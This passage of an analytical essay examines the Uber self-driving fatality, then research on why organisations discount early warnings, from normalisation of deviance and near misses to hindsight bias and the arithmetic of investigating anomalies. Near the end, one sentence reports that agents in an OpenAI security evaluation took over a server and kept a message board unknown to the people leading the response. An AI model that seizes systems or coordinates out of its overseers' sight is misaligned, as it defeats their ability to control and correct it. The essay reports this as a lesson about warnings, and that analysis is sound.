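The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car had no rule for which system's braking commands took priority.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and direction. Volvo's own braking system would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 runs, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

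Volvo had a stake in this result, and the simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and the same model of car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably. The braking system already in Uber's car would probably have saved Herzberg's life, even with the fault in Uber's software.

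### What Uber knew before the crash

People outside the company had seen signs of trouble for at least a year. *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) reported leaked figures from March 2017 showing that human drivers had to take over about every 0.8 miles. After the crash, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reported that Uber's cars had failed more often and more dramatically than its competitors' while the company reduced some precautions.

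One precaution Uber dropped was the second operator. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee watched the road and another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, because a new tablet had made recording simpler and the change let it run more cars. A second operator would very likely have noticed a colleague watching a phone.

Uber's records also list 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. The test car hit something in only two, a bent post and a parked car. Most of the collisions seem to be other drivers' fault, though needless braking by the test car can also cause rear-end collisions. The NTSB doesn't report how many began that way.

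#### Robbie Miller's email

The best-known warning is an 890-word email that Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing-operations group, sent on March 13, five days before the crash. Miller warned that the software was dangerous and complained that operators lacked proper training and kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. The Information, which revealed the email in December 2018, reports that it went to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software.

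Miller wrote in the email that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that Uber shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles, according to MyJoyOnline. Operators had to take control every one to three miles, Smart Cities Dive reports. One car had driven along a pavement in Pittsburgh, and Miller said the company "essentially ignored" the incident for days. He recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85%, stopping tests after every accident and reviewing even minor incidents immediately.

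Damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone, which is hard to reconcile with 37 incidents in a year and a half. Miller may have been counting more kinds of incident. He blamed operators as well as the software, whereas the list of 37 covers only cars in self-driving mode and has no obvious category for a car that drives on a pavement without hitting anything. Fortune (2018) reports that The Information confirmed Miller's claims with current and former employees.

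Accounts of Uber's response to Miller differ slightly. *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash* (Linder, 2018) reports that Uber told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette a manager had replied to Miller and promised to look into his claims. The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash*, citing the Daily Mail, reports that Miller left three days after sending the email, having received no response from the executives he had addressed. Both could be true if the manager who replied wasn't one of those executives. After the crash, Uber included Miller's concerns in its safety review.

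Five days is little time to investigate a fleet, so executives' failure to act on this email is weak evidence that they dismissed it. An earlier exchange is stronger evidence. According to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018), Miller wrote up a near-crash in November 2017 and was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time". That reply treated the frequency of such incidents as a reason not to worry about this one.

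Miller was warning about the whole testing programme, and none of these reports describes him mentioning changing labels, lost positions or jaywalkers. His advice might still have prevented the crash, because an 85% cut would have left about six of the 40 test cars in Tempe, and this car might not have been one of them.

On the public evidence, the labelling fault doesn't count as an ignored glitch, because nobody at Uber is known to have noticed it before the crash. But the NTSB says that some of the changes Uber made afterwards were already planned, and it doesn't identify them. If they included keeping an object's earlier positions, someone had seen the problem before the crash. Uber certainly knew about jaywalkers, frequent takeovers and operators who used their phones.

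### How much of the blame belongs to the software

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their inattention. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

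The evidence against Vasquez is strong. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, which company rules forbade. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. In a later test at the site, a police officer could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, though the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look.

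Marc Green, who writes about human factors in accidents, objects to the NTSB's ranking of the causes. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that the operator was bound to lose vigilance after 72 routine trips around the same route, and he finds it inexplicable that the board treated Uber as only a contributor. The board's own analysis supports much of this argument. The board cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and detect failures less reliably when failures are rare.

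Streaming a show is worse than letting one's attention drift, so Green's argument doesn't excuse Vasquez. But Uber had good reason to expect such behaviour. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though supervisors rarely watched recordings from the in-car cameras. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car. This fits Miller's complaint that operators could keep their jobs after serious mistakes.

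The changing labels were one of several faults that all had to occur for the crash to happen. They help explain why the car did nothing for more than four seconds after detecting a person in the road, but an attentive operator or Volvo's automatic braking would probably still have prevented her death. Software mistakes are expected in a test programme, and Uber had left the job of keeping them from harming other road users almost entirely to a single employee.

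### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard even when it could no longer avoid a collision. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking system could stay enabled.

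Each car again carried two operators. If the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor. The company set up a separate safety department, and any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking in time to avoid her. This suggests that the changes worked as a whole, but it can't show how much the lost positions had mattered, because the new version included many other improvements. In particular, it classified her as a pedestrian, which the old one never did.

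Uber also reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but it tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 29 metres from 45 mph, the speed limit on the road where Herzberg died. At the higher speed, the software has to react to objects much farther away, where they are harder to identify.

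## Why early signals are discounted, and how often that is right

Uber made its self-driving car wait a second before emergency braking because it expected false alarms. Organisations also receive many reports of odd behaviour that lead nowhere, and they can't investigate them all. Accident researchers have studied since the 1970s why people dismiss warnings that turn out to be important. There is much less evidence on how often people are right to dismiss a warning.

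### The incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents and disasters in Britain over an 11-year period. He found that trouble had usually been building up for a long time, which he called the incubation period in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). During this period, people ignore warning signs, misunderstand them or get used to them. As a result, nobody builds the new safeguards needed, and existing ones may decay. The essay *Disaster Incubation* notes that Turner blamed both how people think and how they are organised.

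Turner defined a disaster partly by its effect on beliefs. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Portuguese slides on a later edition of Turner's book, describes a disaster as involving the collapse of precautions that people had accepted as adequate. It also states that knowledge about risks is unevenly spread, and raises the question of who is surprised when a disaster happens.

Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the inquiries into three disasters. The disasters' common features included rigid beliefs within institutions, neglect of outsiders' complaints, and "decoy phenomena", problems that draw attention away from the real danger.

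Anthropic's serving faults of 2025 showed two of these features. A real rounding error was the decoy that hid a compiler bug, and users complained for weeks before the company could confirm that anything was wrong. Rigid beliefs fit the case less well, because Anthropic investigated and changed its mind when it found evidence.

The case also shows a weakness in the concept of an incubation period, because an investigator can nearly always find an earlier starting point. Here the period could have begun in December 2024, when engineers first saw the symptom, or in August 2025, when they removed the workaround. Turner's list is therefore more useful as a guide to what to look for than as an explanation of why people missed a particular fault.

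### Normalisation of deviance

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through the O-rings, rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. NASA had known for years that the seals suffered damage in flight. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan investigated why NASA kept launching. The book popularised the term "normalisation of deviance", which describes how people in an organisation gradually come to accept departures from a safety standard as ordinary.

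Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers tried to solve the problem with heat-resistant putty. The repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers warned about the cold weather but did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

In Vaughan's account, NASA staff repeatedly went through the same cycle of officially recognising a sign of danger, reviewing the evidence, accepting the risk and launching. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, not with the original standard. If each review accepts damage up to 20% worse than the last, ten reviews can still raise the accepted damage to about six times its starting level.

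Vaughan told Times Higher Education that the Challenger launch resulted from an "institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger". Each decision made sense to the people who made it, which distinguishes this process from recklessness. *System Effects*, a chapter on the Challenger and Columbia accidents, adds that NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle while it was still experimental. Many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so damaged seals and falling foam did not stand out. Similarly, developers sell language models while still finding out how they behave.

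Four months before the death in Tempe, an Uber manager reported a near-crash and was told that such incidents happened all the time. This resembles the reasoning Vaughan described, but a single reply is weak evidence of normalisation. Showing normalisation would require records of several decisions in which Uber accepted steadily worse behaviour, and no such records are public.

### Near misses that look like successes

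A near miss is a good outcome in which luck prevented a failure. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people learn from such events. In one study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version they read. Ratings for the near miss and the success were similar, and both differed significantly from ratings for the failure.

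Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near misses affect decisions. In one experiment, both groups saw data about failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. According to the online supplement, the task gave students their payoffs and estimates of wheel damage, and students chose each day's operations. Across these studies, people with information about near misses tended to choose the riskier option.

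The reason was apparently that participants felt safer. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this feeling from the participants' calculated probability of failure, which had not necessarily fallen.

A fault that causes no harm can justify some reassurance. Suppose an engineer thinks a fault has either a 1% or a 10% chance of causing serious harm each time it occurs, and considers the two equally likely. The average risk is 5.5%. If the fault occurs once without harm, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, lowers the average to 5.3%. Ten harmless occurrences lower it to 3.5%. One harmless occurrence alone justifies very little reassurance. If the engineer first learned of the fault from that occurrence, the estimate of overall risk should go up.

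Later studies examined whether describing a near miss differently makes people more careful. *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists, summarises research that separates "resilient" near misses, in which good work prevented the accident, from "vulnerable" ones, in which luck did. People who hear about a resilient near miss take substantially fewer precautions. Those who hear about a vulnerable one take about as many as people who have heard nothing, so even being told that luck prevented an accident doesn't make people more careful.

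OpenAI had something like a near miss shortly before the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents in a security evaluation took over a server, and staff repaired it and then restarted the evaluations. The successful repair may have made the incident look like proof that OpenAI's defences worked. But the people leading the response did not know about the agents' message board, so a lack of information could explain the restart equally well.

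### Reasons suggested by the machine-learning cases

The machine-learning cases suggest five further reasons for discounting. These are inferences from a small number of incidents, with no experiment behind them.

A good overall score tends to outweigh a tester's vague impression. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update because the test results were good, although some testers felt that the model was slightly off. A score can be compared with earlier scores, but it is hard to know how much weight to give a feeling. Trusting the score is often sensible, since it may be based on thousands of answers and the impression on only a few conversations. It is a mistake when the score doesn't measure what is bothering the tester.

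Systems also recover from single errors. Claude often corrected isolated mistakes during the 2025 incident, and Uber's operators took over from the software every few miles. People then see an acceptable result, as they do after a near miss. If a system nearly always recovers, the fault may be unimportant, but only as long as the recovery keeps working. It failed in Tempe, where the operator was looking at a phone.

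People discount early signals because a harmless explanation is usually available. Users provoke chatbots, processors round numbers, and training results vary by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* warned that randomness in the test environments and in the methods makes published results hard to interpret. Such explanations are persuasive because they are often true, but people can test them. Suppose a new model scores two points lower than the old one on an evaluation where the standard deviation between runs is 1.8 points. With one run of each model, the gap is about 0.8 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. If the average gap is still two points after ten runs of each, it is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance is a poor explanation.

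Sometimes a fault is ignored because nobody is responsible for investigating it. The researcher who described GPT-2's strange tokens in 2021 had no duty to find out how models responded to them, and neither did anyone else. Training people to judge risks better wouldn't prevent this, because it can happen without anyone making a bad judgement. Preventing it requires giving someone the job of investigating such faults.

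The weakest of the five reasons is that some oddities are funny. People may share a chatbot's remark about goblins as a joke without reporting it as a fault. But the reason OpenAI gave for not investigating further was that the level didn't look alarming. Humour may even help by drawing attention to a fault. The averaging error in gradient accumulation wasn't funny, and it stayed in widely used software for three years after the first known report.

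### What people think they would have known

Most explanations of ignored warnings come from people who know what happened next. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how this knowledge affects judgement in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003. He gave students short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, including the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes.

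One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the true one, which was false for three of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account. These are the average estimates for the war, with 20 students in each group:

| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
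| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students rated an outcome as more likely when they believed it had happened. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. This tendency is now called hindsight bias.

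Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one version, students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.78 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor, as saying that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event.

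Some change in judgement is reasonable, as Fischhoff acknowledges, because people can learn about the world from an outcome. If a strange token turns out to corrupt data, engineers should worry more about the next strange token. But the outcome can't change how likely the harm looked beforehand.

His other two experiments tested whether people can ignore an outcome they know. In one, 80 students were told an outcome and asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still an average of 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't been told. In the other, 94 students guessed how other students had answered. Those who knew an outcome overestimated how likely it had seemed to the others. Their guesses averaged 8.7 points higher than those of students who had been told nothing.

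FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of hindsight bias and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not reproduce the effect, and Seda and colleagues concluded that the original result has low replicability. The large successful study is good evidence that the bias exists, but the effect may be less dependable than the result of 24 out of 24 suggests.

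Hindsight can also distort people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were. Afterwards, the participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. OpenAI employees who later recalled their doubts about the GPT-4o update may likewise have overestimated how strong those doubts had been.

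For the same reason, investigators should be careful about assigning blame. Fischhoff calls it "unfair and self-defeating" to condemn people for errors in a fallible system without admitting that it is fallible and trying to improve it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes another risk, that people who think past events were predictable may expect to predict future ones and then be surprised repeatedly.

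### Choosing cases by how they ended

Selecting cases because they ended badly causes a different error, which remains even if every account is accurate. Suppose a company has released 200 products, ten of which failed badly:

| | Early complaint | No early complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Failed badly | 9 | 1 |
| Did not fail badly | 171 | 19 |

An early complaint does not help predict which of the company's 200 products will fail. The failure rate is 5% both for products that drew a complaint (9 of 180) and for those that did not (1 of 20). Someone who studies only the ten failures will find that nine had an early warning, and may conclude that the company should have listened. That conclusion leaves out the 171 products that also drew complaints but did not fail.

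Much writing about warning signs covers only cases that ended in failure. In a 2011 article summarised by Engineers Ireland, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen reported that several near misses had preceded every failure they examined, and that people had ignored or misread most of them. This is a good reason to study near misses, but it doesn't show how often they lead to failure, because the study started from the failures. Turner's and Vaughan's work has the same limitation. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments avoid it by comparing people who received different information.

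Comparing complaints about similar products can help show whether an increase is unusual. After a fatal crash in 2009, Toyota recalled six million vehicles because of acceleration problems. According to Engineers Ireland, such problems made up less than 10% of complaints about the Toyota Camry in 2000 and almost 50% in 2009. The share for the Honda Accord was typically below 10% over roughly the same period. Investigations mostly traced this ordinary level of complaints to driver error, and the Camry's increase stood out against it. An increase in complaints still doesn't identify their cause, and publicity can produce more of them.

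If removing a fault stops the harm, that is good evidence that the fault caused it, even if researchers chose the case because of its outcome. But researchers can't use a collection of ignored glitches that turned out to matter to estimate how likely the next odd result is to matter. For that, they would have to list all the oddities reported over some period and follow each one, including those that came to nothing.

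### A thousand oddities

Suppose people at a company notice 1,000 oddities in a year, of which ten matter. A reviewer looks briefly at each one. The reviewer flags eight of the ten that matter, and also 10% of the remaining 990, which is 99. The share of flags that are real is

8 / (8 + 99) = 8 / 107 ≈ 7.5%

A manager who dismissed every flag would be right 99 times out of 107, but would dismiss eight faults that mattered. The review is still informative, because an oddity's chance of mattering rises from 1% to 7.5% if it is flagged and falls to about 0.2% (two of 893) if it is not.

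Whether to act on a flag depends on the costs. Suppose a brief review takes one hour of work and a full investigation takes 20, and that a full investigation always finds a fault that matters in time to prevent the harm. If the company investigates only the flags, it spends 1,000 hours on reviews and 2,140 on investigations, and misses two faults. This table gives the total cost in hours, including the damage from missed faults:

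| Cost of each missed fault | Ignore everything | Review, then investigate flags | Fully investigate everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | **1,000** | 3,340 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 hours | **10,000** | **5,140** | 20,000 |
| 10,000 hours | 100,000 | 23,140 | **20,000** |

Ignoring everything takes the least time overall when a miss wastes 100 hours, reviewing first takes the least at 1,000, and full investigation takes the least at 10,000. Reviewing first becomes the better choice at about 390 hours per miss, and full investigation at about 8,430. If the brief review took ten hours instead of one, it would not be worth doing until a miss wasted about 1,520 hours, so at 1,000 hours per miss the company would do better to ignore everything.

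The result also depends heavily on how many oddities matter. If the number were 100 instead of ten, 80 of 170 flags would be real, or 47%. Published counts of silent faults don't measure this. The 32 silent problems that Wen and colleagues found in training software, for example, were confirmed defects, but not necessarily ones that later harmed a finished model.

A few results suggest that many faults do little damage. No serious harm has been traced to under-trained tokens, and the models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on faulty machines had mostly normal scores. Google's system for replaying suspicious training steps comes closest to the worked example, since 6% of its replays confirmed a hardware error.

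### Following up every puzzle, or sorting by severity

Programmers who train models often recommend investigating far more than this arithmetic seems to justify. After reproducing a well-known experiment in training an agent from human feedback, Matthew Rahtz advised others in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) to follow up whenever a result confused them. Karpathy recommends being "thorough, defensive, paranoid", and says that patience and attention to detail correlate most strongly with success in this work.

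The advice to stop and investigate oddities suits the case it was meant for, one person building a model that isn't yet working. That person meets few oddities, can stop at any time, and may waste weeks if an early mistake stays in the code. A company with millions of users receives more reports of odd behavior than it could investigate, so it has to sort them by how much harm each problem could do and how easily the company could reverse that harm.

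Karpathy's method also makes problems easier to investigate. At each step, the programmer states what should happen, then either confirms it with an experiment or keeps looking until they find the problem. Adding only a little untested complexity at a time limits the possible causes, so the programmer knows where to start looking. If a team instead makes ten changes at once and the model gets worse, it has to consider ten single changes and 45 pairs of changes.

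Investigating everything can make sense for a large organisation if a miss would be catastrophic. Électricité de France, which runs nuclear power plants, tracks anything even slightly unusual at each plant, investigates quickly and reports anomalies publicly, according to a paper quoted by Engineers Ireland. The same policy would be hard to justify for a chatbot's verbal habits. But severity is difficult to judge before anyone knows the cause, so a team that sorts reports by severity should still run quick checks on those that look trivial, such as asking a chatbot to repeat a strange token, which takes less time than deciding how important the token is.

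#### Automated checks

Software can reduce the effort needed for a first look. *TFCheck* (2019) describes an early tool that watches a model's training for known problems. The user chooses whether it should log a warning, which someone might miss, or stop the run, possibly for a false alarm. Its evaluation used four real programs with bugs, seven with deliberately inserted faults and four written to imitate known problems.

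*Training with Confidence* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool that automatically infers rules from training runs that go well, then checks whether new runs follow them. One such rule is that copies of a layer on different processors should stay identical, which they failed to do in BLOOM. Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. It also found six previously unknown bugs in widely used training libraries.

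Eighteen out of 20 is impressive, but with only 20 errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A high detection rate also does little to reduce the number of false alarms. In the example with 1,000 oddities, catching nine of the ten important faults instead of eight would raise the share of flags that are real only from 7.5% to 8.3%. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% of the harmless oddities would raise it to about 45%. Staff would then have much less reason to assume the next flag is another false alarm, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did when they dismissed correct warnings about training environments.
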